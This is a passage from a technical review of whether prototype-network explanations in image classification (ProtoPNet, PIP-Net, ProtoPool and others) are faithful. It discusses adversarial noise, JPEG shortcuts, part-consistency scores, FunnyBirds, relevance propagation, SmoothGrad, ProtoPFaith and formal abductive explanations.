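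Hoffmann and colleagues tested this attack on 200 photographs, trying to move each of the five highest-scoring prototypes. They counted a photograph as a success if at least one prototype moved, which is a generous criterion. The attack succeeded on 99.5% of the photographs with ResNet-18 as the backbone and on 93.0% with ResNet-34. Training the networks on adversarial examples lowered the success rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but accuracy on clean photographs fell from 75.8% to 56.3% with ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% with ResNet-34.

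They added the noise only to the patches involved in the comparison, so the result doesn't show whether the box is in the right place. Even a box that contained every pixel the match depends on could end up on a stomach and be labelled as a head. But if noise on the relevant patches moves ProtoPNet's matches this easily, some of the benchmark's 23.7% is probably general fragility that has little to do with the pixels outside the box.

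Hoffmann and colleagues also report that noise of the same strength reduced the accuracy of both networks to zero when it was aimed at the class instead of one prototype. Accuracy fell by only 5 to 12 points in Sacha and colleagues' benchmark, far less than in a worst case, because the search is designed to lower one prototype's score and wrong answers are only a by-product.

*Birds look like cars* (2025) places both studies in the literature on adversarial examples and assumes an attacker, or a tester, with full access to the network. Its own attack repeats the projection step with unrelated images, so that the prototypes no longer show anything informative. It does not change the test photograph.

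### Compression as a hidden cue

In their second experiment, which needs no attacker, Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 bird species at random. They saved the photographs of those species as JPEG files at 20% quality, which leaves faint artefacts that people hardly notice. They trained ProtoPNet on the mixture and tested it twice, once with the same species compressed and once with the original files. A similar mixture could arise by accident when a hospital collects scans from several machines.

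| Backbone | Accuracy with compression (%) | Accuracy on the originals (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2 | 44.8 | 35.4 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1 | 46.1 | 36.0 |
| VGG-19 | 81.1 | 49.6 | 31.5 |

These averages understate the failure, because the photographs of the other 100 species are identical in both tests. The whole loss falls on the species whose photographs had been compressed. If ResNet-34 started at about 82% on both halves, it dropped to about 10% on the half that had been compressed. The network had learned to use the artefacts to recognise species.

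The explanation gave no sign of this. The network's matches between bird parts and prototypes looked reasonable on the compressed photograph, but the same prototypes scored much lower on the uncompressed one, although the two photographs look the same to a person. JPEG artefacts cover the whole picture, including the area inside the box, so even a perfectly placed box would not show whether the network responded to a wing's feathers or to the compression.

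This problem is easier to fix than the first. When Hoffmann and colleagues compressed each training image with a probability of one half, regardless of species, ResNet-34 reached 76.58% with compression and 77.70% without. The scores became steadier, though not completely steady. Hoffmann and colleagues describe their paper as a call for caution and don't dispute that prototype explanations are generally useful.

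### Random noise around a traced region

Schlinge and colleagues adapted the benchmark in 2025 to use random noise instead of crafted noise. They located the region with relevance propagation instead of the enlarged map and drew a box around the top 5% of pixels. They then added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 outside the box, and repeated this for the five highest-scoring prototypes of each photograph.

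They also renamed the measures, which can cause confusion. Sacha and colleagues' PLC became VLC (visualisation location change), and their PAC became PSC (prototype similarity change). In Schlinge and colleagues' paper, PLC instead means the number of cells the best match moves. The figures below are for the CUB birds.

| Network | Change in the box (VLC, %) | Change in the score (PSC, %) | Movement of the best match (cells) |
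|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 42.8 | 3.70 | 0.24 |
| ProtoPool | 44.9 | 43.97 | 1.73 |
| PIP-Net | 43.5 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

ProtoPNet's score changed by 3.7%, compared with 23.7% under crafted noise. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the box, the strength of the noise and the choice of prototypes differed, among other things. Still, we would expect crafted noise to change the score more if much of the benchmark's effect comes from carefully aligning many weak influences.

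The boxes moved by more than 40% in all three networks, even in PIP-Net, where the best cell and its score barely changed. PIP-Net's instability therefore comes from how the boxes are drawn. Schlinge and colleagues conclude that noise on irrelevant pixels affects relevance propagation in general. The maps this method produces probably make the problem worse, because they consist of many small, scattered spots, and the smallest box around them depends on the outermost ones. If a 120 by 120 pixel box loses one spot at its edge and shrinks to 120 by 80, the VLC is 33%.

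A box around scattered spots can also be large, which leaves fewer pixels outside it to disturb. The scores may then change less, so a low PSC does not mean that a small region contains the evidence.

ProtoPool's 44% is surprising for mild random noise, and its similarity function may partly explain it. ProtoPool takes the highest value in the similarity map and subtracts the map's average. If the highest value is 2.0 and the average is 1.9, the score is 0.1. If the highest value then falls by just 2%, to 1.96, the score falls by 40%. Schlinge and colleagues found that ProtoPool's patch embeddings were poorly separated in their experiments, which would make such flat maps common.

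They take PIP-Net's 0.03% as a sign that relevance propagation finds the pixels that matter to this network, but another of their experiments weakens that reading. They altered whole photographs slightly, inside and outside the box, by combining noise, blur, JPEG compression and shifts in brightness and colour. PIP-Net's scores changed by only 0.47%, compared with 16.93% for ProtoPNet and 49.31% for ProtoPool. PIP-Net is trained to give the same answer for two altered versions of a picture, and its softmax scores can change little when they are near the top of their range. If mild changes anywhere in the photograph barely affect its score, then a stable score when only pixels outside the box change tells us little about whether the box is in the right place.

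Schlinge and colleagues recommend relevance propagation over the enlarged map, but they ran this test only on relevance propagation. So we can't tell from their figures which of the two leaves out fewer of the pixels a match depends on.

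## Does a region on a sensible object part show that the explanation is faithful?

An explanation is plausible if the highlighted region lies on a part of the bird that a person would name, such as the head, but this doesn't show that the explanation is faithful. The head's pixels need not have produced the match, because the patch embedding at the head may also carry information about the tail or the background. Checking where the region lies is quicker than running noise and deletion tests, which need several runs of the network for every photograph.

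Suppose some entries of the embedding over a sparrow's head describe the head and others describe the tail. ProtoPNet's squared distance adds up the differences over all entries. For a bird whose head and tail both resemble those in the prototype's source image, the squared distance might be 0.05, which gives a score of 3.04. If only the tail differs and adds 0.95, the squared distance rises to 1 and the score falls to 0.69. The head cell can still be the best match in the photograph, so the box stays on the head. The user sees a low score next to two nearly identical heads and concludes that the network found the heads different. ProtoPNet's training does nothing to prevent this, because its loss rewards telling species apart by any pixels that affect the embedding.

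### Counting the parts inside a box

Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, turned the check into two scores. They use the CUB bird photographs, in which annotators have marked the positions of 15 body parts. For each prototype, they go through the test photographs of its species:

1. Enlarge the similarity map and find its peak.
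2. Centre a box of 72 by 72 pixels on the peak.
3. Note which of the 15 parts lie inside the box.

A prototype is consistent if its box contains the same part in at least 80% of the photographs. With 30 photographs, the box must contain the same part, such as the beak, in at least 24. The *consistency score* is the percentage of prototypes that are consistent.

For the *stability score*, they add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each photograph and repeat the three steps. The score is the percentage of photographs in which the box contains exactly the same parts as before, averaged over all prototypes. These are their results with ResNet-34 as the backbone:

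| Network | Consistency (%) | Stability (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0 | 21.6 | 70.1 |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1 | 53.8 | 79.2 |
| ProtoPool | 32.4 | 57.6 | 80.3 |
| TesNet | 53.3 | 65.4 | 82.8 |
| Huang and colleagues' own network | 70.6 | 72.1 | 84.0 |

The consistency score detects a fault that tests of faithfulness can miss. One prototype for the yellow-billed cuckoo peaked on the wing in some photographs and on the belly or feet in others. Even if each box contained exactly the pixels the network used, nobody could say what this prototype stands for. On each of the five backbones that Huang and colleagues tested, more than two thirds of ProtoPNet's prototypes failed the consistency test. A few well-chosen examples would not have revealed this. Schlinge and colleagues sensibly evaluate consistency alongside separate measures of misalignment.

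Huang and colleagues also found that more accurate networks generally had higher scores, which they took as a sign that matching the right parts helps classification. The link is weaker with newer backbones. In *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained ProtoPNet with DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained without labels, as its backbone. With three prototypes per species, the network reached 88.5% accuracy, although only 0.77% of its prototypes were consistent.

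That network still had a stability score of 68.4%, probably because of how stability is defined. A box on empty sky contains no parts before or after the noise is added, so it counts as stable. In Zhu and colleagues' example pictures, most of this network's heat does lie on the background.

### The same box for every network

Both scores use a box of 72 by 72 pixels for every backbone, and their formulas don't include the receptive field. Two networks with peaks in the same places therefore get the same score, even if one computes its embeddings from the pixels in the box and the other from the whole photograph. The box covers about 10% of a 224-pixel image. Such a box over the central cell would hold about 21% of the influence in ResNet-50 and 15% in ResNet-34, based on the bell curves measured on pretrained backbones in 2021.

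A part also counts wherever it lies inside the box, so the peak can miss it by up to 36 pixels in each direction. The 16-pixel error in ResNet-34's heat maps would therefore often go unnoticed. A prototype on the head has an advantage because CUB marks the beak, crown, forehead, throat and eyes separately, and they are all close together. CUB also counts the left and right wings as two parts, and one of them is usually hidden in a side view, so a prototype that reliably finds whichever wing is visible can fail.

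Carmichael and colleagues call the fixed region a "notable weakness" but use the scores to compare their results with earlier work. They adjust the formula to count only photographs in which the part is visible. They also score the same trained networks using both the enlarged map and their own receptive-field method to locate the region. With VGG-16, consistency was 44.1% with the enlarged map and 69.5% with their method. With a shortened ResNet-50, the enlarged map scored higher, at 53.5% compared with 47.9%. The score therefore depends on both how the researcher locates the region and what the prototypes have learned.

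A network can score highly and still have the fault in the sparrow example. Zhu and colleagues' own network, also built on DINOv2, has a consistency of 66.4% and a stability of 83.0%. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) painted over a part with the image's mean colour and measured how much evidence a network still assigned to it. In one example, Zhu and colleagues' network kept 99% of the original evidence. Other part-based transformers kept 75% to 95%, while a network that processes each part separately kept 3%. In the networks that kept 75% or more, most of the evidence assigned to the part must have come from elsewhere in the image. Vision transformers mix information across the whole image more freely than convolutional networks do, so these percentages can't be transferred to ProtoPNet, but they show that an explanation can highlight a consistent location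 and still be unfaithful.

### Birds with removable parts

Painting over part of a real photograph produces an image unlike those the network was trained on. In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) avoid this by rendering birds on a computer, so they can produce the same scene with and without the tail. Each of their 50 invented species has its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail, attached to the same neutral body. The 50,000 training images include birds with missing parts, so an image of a bird without a tail is similar to those the network was trained on.

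The *single deletion* test measures how much each part matters. Hesse and colleagues remove one part at a time and record how far the class score falls. They rank the parts by this drop and compare that ranking with the one implied by the explanation. For ProtoPNet, each box contributes its similarity score times its weight to the parts it covers. The test score is ½ + ρ/2, where ρ is the average rank correlation between the two rankings. A score of 1 means the rankings have the same order, 0.5 means there is no correlation, and 0 means the order is reversed.

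*Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks* (Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński, 2024) reports a score of 0.75 for ProtoPNet on this test, after correcting an error in the published code. Hesse and colleagues had reported 0.24 in 2023, the lowest value of any method they could score. That value corresponds to a correlation of −0.52, which would have meant that the explanations tended to rank the parts backwards. The post hoc methods that Hesse and colleagues scored on an ordinary ResNet-50 reached only 0.53 to 0.59, so ProtoPNet's explanations are comparatively good on this test.

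They do worse on *target sensitivity*. This test takes two other species, each of which shares two different parts with the bird in the picture, and checks whether the explanation for each species favours the parts it shares. Guessing would score about 0.5. ProtoPNet scored 0.46 before the correction and 0.56 after it, so its boxes give little information about which parts support which species. The best post hoc method on ResNet-50 scored 0.98.

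Some of the remaining error comes from the boxes. In one of Opłatek and colleagues' examples, a box covered nearly the whole bird, so the eyes received an importance of 333 although the similarity map gave them none. When they used the similarity maps directly, single deletion rose from 0.75 to 0.83 and target sensitivity from 0.56 to 0.64. Other scores fell, including one from 0.91 to 0.84 on a test that removes every part the explanation treats as unimportant and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Large boxes do well on this test because they mark almost everything as important.

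Opłatek and colleagues also trained ProtoPNet on several backbones and suggest that receptive field size explains some of the differences. VGG19, which has a narrower field than ResNet50, scored lower on single deletion (0.48 against 0.73) but higher on target sensitivity (0.80 against 0.50). These results conflict, so the comparison does not clearly support the idea that a narrower field makes the explanation more correct.

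Hesse and colleagues also examined 1,000 of ProtoPNet's matches:

- In 510 of them, the box on the test image and the box on the prototype's image had at least one kind of part in common.
- In 26.3%, the box on the test image touched no part at all, though it may have touched the body, which doesn't count as a part.
- In 18.5%, it contained four or five of the five parts.

Opłatek and colleagues give no corrected values for these counts, so we can't tell whether the error affected them. The first count concerns similarity, because a person would not say that a beak looks like a foot. The other two concern the box's position and size. Removing background objects almost never lowered ProtoPNet's class score by 5% or more, so boxes that miss the bird can again make the model look more biased toward the background than it is.

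Janusz and colleagues compared prototype networks on FunnyBirds in 2026. But the FunnyBirds tests measure the class score, which combines many prototypes, so they don't show whether a particular prototype with a box on the head depends on the tail. One could test this with the same images by removing the tail, running the network again and recording the prototype's similarity score at the head cell.

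### Better localisation without better faithfulness

If landing on the right part were a sign of faithfulness, training a network to produce better-placed heat maps should also make those maps more faithful. Akter tested this in October 2026 with Grad-CAM, instead of prototypes, on 3,064 brain MRI slices from 233 patients who each had one of three types of tumour. One ResNet-50 had ordinary training, and the other had an extra loss term that rewards heat maps for changing in the same way as the scan when it is flipped or cropped. Neither network saw the tumour outlines during training. The figures are averages over five splits of the patients.

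| Measure | Ordinary training | With the extra term |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 93.63 | 94.87 |
| Hottest pixel lies in the tumour (% of scans) | 27.24 | 36.02 |
| Share of the heat inside the tumour (%) | 11.17 | 18.01 |
| Insertion test (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion test (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The heat maps moved towards the tumour, but the three tests of faithfulness disagreed. Scores improved on the insertion test, which restores pixels in order of importance. They got worse on the deletion test and did not change on the test that removes whole regions. The changes in the insertion and deletion scores were smaller than the variation between splits, which was 0.06 to 0.07. The study therefore gives no evidence of a general gain in faithfulness, but it can't rule out a small one.

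This dataset also shows why a better-placed map can be less faithful. Earlier research found that the tumour type can be predicted from information outside the tumour, such as which slice of the brain the scan shows. For pituitary tumours, both networks were more than 94% accurate, yet the hottest pixel lay in the tumour in only 7% of scans with ordinary training and 13% with the extra term. If the classifier relies on the surroundings, a map that highlights them is faithful, and a map that highlighted the tumour instead would hide the shortcut.

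Akter's numbers don't apply to prototypes, because the study used one dataset, one backbone, one random seed and one explanation method, and because Grad-CAM explains a class score whereas ProtoPNet's map explains a match with one vector. The reasoning still applies, since both methods enlarge a coarse feature map whose cells can depend on most of the image. For prototypes too, an improvement in consistency is no evidence that the box contains the pixels that produced the match.

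### Do people see the same similarity?

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations on people in 19 studies, each with 50 online participants, most of whom knew little about machine learning. In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible species and picked the one they thought was right, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The studies hid the species names so that participants couldn't use their own knowledge of birds.

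| Explanation | Correct predictions believed (%) | Wrong predictions believed (%) | Right species picked from four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 33.8 |

The last column covers only photographs that the network classified correctly. With every explanation method, participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions. They could not see what the network computed, so their confidence is not evidence that an explanation is faithful. For Grad-CAM, Kim and colleagues also found almost no correlation between participants' confidence and how well the heat map covered the object.

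They also asked participants to rate how similar each highlighted region looked to its prototype. For ProtoTree, the correlation between these ratings and the network's scores was close to zero (0.06). For ProtoPNet, they found no significant relation, but the reported correlations (−0.25 and −0.52) and p-values (0.49 and 0.12) are consistent with a calculation on only ten points, too few to detect even a fairly strong relation.

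*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE's questions because fine-grained ratings of a vague concept such as similarity vary a lot from person to person. HIVE also hid the similarity scores and grouped the prototypes by class, so participants did not follow the network's procedure. Kim and colleagues had simplified the explanations because pilot participants found the full versions overwhelming. HIVE therefore tests a reduced form of the explanations, though real users might need one too.

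### Recognising birds by car parts

In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek show that a network's accuracy depends little on whether its prototypes make sense to people. They started with ProtoViT, a prototype network with a vision transformer backbone, trained on the CUB birds. They replaced each prototype with the most similar embedding they could find in photographs of cars, then trained the network further. In a second version, they took the replacements from 13 bird species not in CUB.

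| Backbone | Original accuracy (%) | With prototypes from other birds (%) | With prototypes from cars (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2 | 85.6 | 85.7 |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1 | 84.2 | 83.6 |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5 | 79.7 | 77.8 |

The two larger networks lost at most 2.5 points. In one explanation, the strongest evidence for a least auklet was the similarity between its eye and a car's headlight, which scored 3.23 out of a possible 4. This probably works because the classifier needs prototypes only as fixed points for measuring similarity. If the new points still separate the species, the last layer can learn new weights for them. A user would notice a headlight at once but would find it harder to spot prototypes from the wrong birds. With those prototypes, the two larger networks lost less than 2 points.

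One test of whether a finding like this concerns receptive fields is whether a perfectly placed box would solve the problem. It would not help here, because the network would still match an eye with a headlight even if the box contained every pixel that the auklet's embedding depends on. The same is true of the similarity ratings in HIVE and the beaks matched with feet in FunnyBirds. These findings concern which vectors the network treats as similar. By contrast, the evidence that remained after Tomczyk and colleagues painted over a part came from pixels outside the region, so an accurate box would have to include those pixels.

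Baniecki and Biecek's other attack could involve either fault. They trained PIP-Net on images of skin lesions so that a small patch in a corner switched its diagnosis between benign and malignant. The attack succeeded on about 85% of the altered images, and they could make the explanation leave out the patch. The patch may have acted through the wide receptive fields of cells over the lesion, or the cell over the patch may have matched a prototype that looks nothing like the patch. Their measurements don't distinguish between these possibilities. Checking whether the similarity scores at cells over the lesion change when the patch is added could do so.

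## Do other attribution methods find the right pixels?

The enlarged map can misplace a match because it leaves out what the backbone does between the pixels and the feature map. Relevance propagation and SmoothGrad, which did better than the enlarged map in the deletion tests, trace the similarity score back through the backbone's layers. ProtoPFaith, the method behind Wolf and colleagues' Shapley-based maps, estimates how the match changes when pixels are removed in different combinations. These methods only map what the network already does, so they don't narrow its receptive fields.

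### Sharing out the similarity score

Relevance propagation divides the network's score among the input pixels, working backward layer by layer. Each unit passes its relevance back to the units that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1 to its value, they receive 4 and 2. The relevances in every layer should therefore add up to the same constant, which *EventRPG* (2024) calls the conservation property. This property doesn't guarantee that the right pixels receive the relevance, since a rule that always gave the whole score to the top-left pixel would also satisfy it.

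The general method dates from 2015. Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *This looks more like that*, adapted it to ProtoPNet as Prototypical Relevance Propagation by adding a rule for the layer that compares embeddings with prototypes. The best-matching cell receives the whole similarity score, and the rule splits it among the 128 entries of that cell's vector. If d_c is the squared difference between embedding and prototype in entry c, the entry's share is

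share_c = (1/(d_c + ε)) / Σ_k (1/(d_k + ε))

The entries that agree best get the largest shares. With only three entries and squared differences of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, for example, the shares are about 90%, 9% and 1%. In the training photograph that supplied the prototype, every difference is zero, so all 128 entries get equal shares. The map is therefore not blank for that photograph, whereas a plain gradient map would be. But an entry that is close to zero in almost every photograph counts as much as one that encodes a distinctive feature.

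In the convolutional layers, Gautam and colleagues count only positive contributions. If three inputs contribute 3, 1 and −2, the first two get three quarters and one quarter of the relevance, and the third gets none.

### The yellow square on the stop signs

To test the maps, Gautam and colleagues added a shortcut to the training data. They put a yellow square, like a sticky note, on some of the stop signs, then trained ProtoPNet with a ResNet-34 backbone to sort traffic signs into five classes, with ten prototypes per class. They then removed the prototypes whose enlarged maps seemed to show the square and retrained the last layer. The table gives the accuracy on stop signs.

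| Training stop signs with the square | Version of the network | Accuracy with the square (%) | Accuracy without it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Original | 100 | 6.5 |
| All | Prototypes 6 and 8 removed | 21.6 | 38.2 |
| All | Last layer then retrained | 88.8 | 38.2 |
| Half | Original | 100 | 94.6 |
| Half | Prototypes 4 and 9 removed | 100 | 93.0 |
| Half | Last layer then retrained | 100 | 94.5 |

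When every training stop sign had the square, the network could hardly recognise a stop sign without it. None of the enlarged maps clearly marked the square, but the maps for prototypes 6 and 8 came closest. Removing these two prototypes seemed to fix most of the problem. But retraining the last layer, which can only reweight the eight remaining prototypes, brought accuracy on signs with the square back to 88.8%, so those eight must also have carried information about the square.

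When half of the signs had the square, the enlarged maps covered broad areas beside it and pointed to prototypes 4 and 9, but removing those prototypes made almost no difference. Relevance propagation highlighted the square for all ten prototypes, strongly for seven and weakly for three.

In a third version, 15% of the stop signs had the square and the label "speed limit". The trained network recognised 1.0% of stop signs with the square. In the enlarged maps, a single speed-limit prototype appeared responsible. Removing that prototype raised the recognition rate to 6.5%, but retraining the last layer lowered it to 2.5%. The relevance maps showed that almost all speed-limit prototypes responded to the square.

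The retraining results are the strongest part of this evidence because they don't depend on any map. They show that the shortcut was spread over many prototypes, as the relevance maps suggested. But the evidence lacks a control. Relevance maps might highlight a bright yellow square even in a network that ignored it. Training on signs that carry the square equally often in every class would test this.

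Gautam and colleagues also used the relevance maps to sort training images into those with and without the square. One clustering method was 99.6% accurate when half of the stop signs had the square. This is useful for cleaning a dataset, but maps that only reacted to the square's edges might be just as easy to sort.

### Does the traced map depend on the prototype?

There is a mathematical reason to want such a control. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) studied the positive-only rule that Gautam and colleagues use. This rule passes relevance back through each layer by multiplying it by a matrix with no negative entries. They prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, which produces the same map from every starting point, apart from its overall strength.

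Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 70% of its relevance to the unit in the same position and 30% to the other. After one layer, the split is 70 to 30 if all the relevance starts in the first unit, and 30 to 70 if it starts in the second. After three layers the splits are 53 to 47 and 47 to 53, and after ten they differ by about a hundredth of a percentage point, so the map hardly depends on where the relevance started.

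Sixt and colleagues found this effect in VGG-16 and ResNet-50. In VGG-16, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same picture were almost identical. Convergence is slower across positions than within a cell because the kernels overlap only partly.

For a prototype network, this suggests that relevance propagation is better at showing where a cell gets its input than why the cell matched one prototype and not another. For two prototypes that match the same cell, the method starts with different shares for the cell's entries but could produce nearly the same map. The deletion tests don't rule this out, because blackening the pixels that feed a cell most strongly would probably disturb its match with any prototype. Comparing the maps of different prototypes at the same cell would test this directly.

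*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) is more favourable, arguing that such maps represent the input information used in the decision rather than score the inputs. It also notes that they have helped to detect spurious correlations. The stop signs fit this reading. *ProtoMask* (2025), a prototype network guided by image segmentation, still uses the method to get more truthful maps than enlargement gives.

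### SmoothGrad multiplied by the input

SmoothGrad avoids this convergence because it uses ordinary gradients, in which positive and negative effects can cancel. For a similarity score s and an image x, the version that Xu-Darme and colleagues tested gives pixel value x_j the attribution

M_j = x_j × (1/N) × Σ_i ∂s/∂x_j, evaluated at x + n_i

Each n_i is a fresh sample of random noise. Xu-Darme and colleagues used N = 10 noisy copies and set the standard deviation of the noise to 0.2 times the range of the pixel values. This requires ten forward and backward passes through the network. Relevance propagation took about 1.4 times as long on their graphics card, so both methods are fast enough for everyday use.

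SmoothGrad's noise matters most in the photograph that supplied the prototype, where the match is perfect and the gradient of the score is therefore zero. Adding noise makes the match imperfect, which produces a gradient. But if the embedding responded linearly to the noise, opposite noise would give opposite gradients, and the average over many copies would return to zero. With only ten copies, the gradients would not cancel completely, so part of the map would be due to chance, although pixels with more influence would still tend to have larger values. Real backbones are not linear, and SmoothGrad beat the enlarged map on the prototypes of all five networks in the deletion tests, so the method is evidently still useful there.

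Multiplying by the input gives no attribution to a pixel with the value zero, however strongly the match depends on it. In standardised images, zero is the average colour of the ImageNet photographs, so plumage of that colour would get little attribution.

The two methods can also give different results for the same network. SmoothGrad placed about 17 of ProtoTree's prototypes off the bird, while relevance propagation placed only one there. Neither method did better on the deletion test for every network, so a user who has only the two maps cannot tell which to trust.

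### ProtoPFaith and the Shapley value

The *Shapley value* divides a team's winnings among its players, which here are pixels. One starts with every pixel set to a neutral *baseline* value, restores the real pixels one at a time, and records how much each changes the output. A pixel's Shapley value is the change it causes, averaged over all possible orders.

Suppose an image has three pixels, A, B and C. Alone, A raises the output by 1 and B has no effect, but together they form an edge that raises the output by 7. C always adds 2.

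| Order of restoring | Added by A | Added by B | Added by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| B, C, A | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| C, B, A | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The averages add up to 9, the output for the whole image. The same calculation as a formula, for a set P of pixels and an output f, is

ψ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (|P| − |S| − 1)! / |P|! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

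where S runs over all sets of pixels that do not contain i. Three pixels have only eight subsets, but 50,176 pixels have 2 to the power of 50,176, so nobody can compute the exact values for a photograph.

Wolf and colleagues approximate Shapley values with DASP, a method from 2019. For each of several subset sizes, DASP describes the input from a random subset of pixels by a mean and a variance instead of listing the subsets. It carries both through every layer to estimate the expected effect of adding a given pixel, then averages the effects across sizes. The calculation assumes that the values inside the network are independent and normally distributed, which they are not. As a result, the axioms that Wolf and colleagues require, which hold for exact Shapley values, hold only approximately for these maps.

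With 32 network evaluations per input feature, one image took about 90 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics card. At that rate, the 5,794 test photographs of CUB would take one card almost a year.

ProtoPFaith also requires changes to the network. Wolf and colleagues drop ProtoPNet's logarithm, so the class score becomes a weighted sum of squared distances, and they limit the entries of the patch embeddings to values between 0 and 1. The Shapley values then divide the squared distance among the pixels. This distance is zero for the photograph that supplied the prototype. If the baseline image is at a squared distance of 5, the photograph's Shapley values add up to −5, and the pixels with the most negative values contributed most to the match.

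The choice of baseline affects every attribution value. A pixel that already has the baseline colour gets an attribution of exactly zero, because restoring it changes nothing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, lists an unstated baseline as a common source of failure, along with altered images that don't look like real ones. Wolf and colleagues set removed pixels to zero in their evaluation. Zero is a brownish grey in their standardised photographs of birds and dogs but black in their chest X-rays, so setting a pixel to zero removes different information in each.

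### What the thousandfold gain means

Wolf and colleagues score their removal test with the *area over the perturbation curve*. This score subtracts the new squared distance at each step from the original one, which is zero, and sums the differences, so more negative scores are better. The last column, calculated from the other two scores, shows how many times larger ProtoPFaith's score is in magnitude.

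| Dataset | Backbone | Enlarged map | ProtoPFaith | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | ResNeXt50 | −0.000446 | −3.72 | 8,300 |
| Birds | ResNet50 | −0.000223 | −2.85 | 12,800 |
| Birds | Wide-ResNet50 | −0.000834 | −3.08 | 3,700 |
| Dogs | ResNeXt50 | −0.001767 | −1.85 | 1,000 |
| Dogs | ResNet50 | −0.000516 | −3.01 | 5,800 |
| Dogs | Wide-ResNet50 | −0.000717 | −3.01 | 4,200 |
| Chest X-rays | ConvNet | −0.001360 | −8.82 | 6,500 |
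| Chest X-rays | ResNet | −0.000012 | −31.91 | 2,700,000 |

When the enlarged map's score is almost zero, the ratio mainly reflects how close to zero that score is. On birds, ProtoPFaith scored slightly worse on ResNet50 than on Wide-ResNet50, but the ratio for ResNet50 is more than three times as large, only because the enlarged map's score was even closer to zero.

The most extreme case is the ResNet for X-rays, whose training had collapsed, leaving it with only one distinct prototype for one class and two for the other. If the enlarged map had scored −0.0001 for this network, which is still practically zero, the ratio would have fallen from 2.7 million to about 320,000.

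Squaring the distance also exaggerates the gap, since moving the embedding 32 times as far from the prototype makes the squared distance about a thousand times as large. The test also favours ProtoPFaith because it removes pixels much as the Shapley calculation does, by overwriting them with a fixed value. Without a random map for comparison, we can't tell whether the enlarged map did better or worse than chance.

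(The scores are not average distances either. The published formula sums over classes, prototypes and steps, but divides by the sum of these three counts where an average would need their product. This cancels out in the ratios, but it makes scores from different datasets hard to compare.)

The direction of the result is credible because it is the same in all eight comparisons and agrees with the deletion tests. ProtoPFaith finds pixels whose removal disturbs the match, whereas the pixels at the enlarged map's peak hardly affect it. The result does not mean that ProtoPFaith is a thousand times more faithful than the enlarged map.

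### A better map may not show a part

ProtoPFaith's maps for birds cover the head and body for most prototypes, and they include large areas of background. On the X-rays, the maps of one test image looked similar for most prototypes. Wolf and colleagues concede that their explanations are harder to interpret and can't be cropped to a piece of the image. If the match depends on most of the bird, a faithful map should look like this, but the user can no longer explain the match as a resemblance between two heads.

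To keep the familiar format, Xu-Darme and colleagues show only the top 2% of pixels in their maps, which again discards evidence. ProtoTree's matches collapsed only after about 7% of the image was removed, so the top 2% leaves out many pixels that mattered. Xu-Darme and colleagues also take the absolute value of each attribution before selecting the top 2%, so a pixel that lowered the similarity can appear in the region that supposedly matched.

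A more basic objection is that these maps are explanations added after the network is trained, and prototype networks were supposed to make such explanations unnecessary. This objection doesn't justify keeping the enlarged map, which is also drawn afterwards and uses less information about the network. But it does count against the claim that the whole explanation is built into the model. Xu-Darme and colleagues conclude that prototype networks with deep convolutional backbones are not explainable by design.

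### A guarantee about the matches

*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) examines how many matches a user must know to be certain of the decision, rather than which pixels matter. It defines an *abductive latent explanation* as a set of facts about an image's patch embeddings such that any other image for which those facts hold must get the same class.

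They illustrate the need for this with an invented network that distinguishes two species of penguin using five prototypes. One image scores 1 for emperor beak, 3 for emperor neck patch, 1 for black back with white belly, 8 for royal beak and 2 for royal crest. The weights turn these scores into 47 points for "emperor" and 115 for "royal". If the explanation shows only the best match, the reader learns that the bird is a royal penguin because its royal beak scored 8. But a second image that scores 6 for emperor beak and 7 for emperor neck patch, with the other scores unchanged, has the same best match, and the network classifies it as an emperor, with 137 points against 115 for "royal".

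Adding the second-best match, the emperor neck patch with a score of 3, is enough to make the decision certain. This match is evidence for the losing species, but it limits all remaining scores to between 0 and 3. Even in the case most favourable to the emperor, "emperor" then gets 81 points and "royal" 95.

This *top-k* method adds prototypes in order of their scores until no other class can win. Another method uses the distances between prototypes. If a patch embedding is at distance 1 from prototype A, and A is at distance 5 from prototype B, the embedding must be between 4 and 6 from B, so its similarity to B is at most 0.06 by ProtoPNet's formula. The algorithm collects such facts about cells and prototypes until the class is certain, then drops each one that turns out to be unnecessary.

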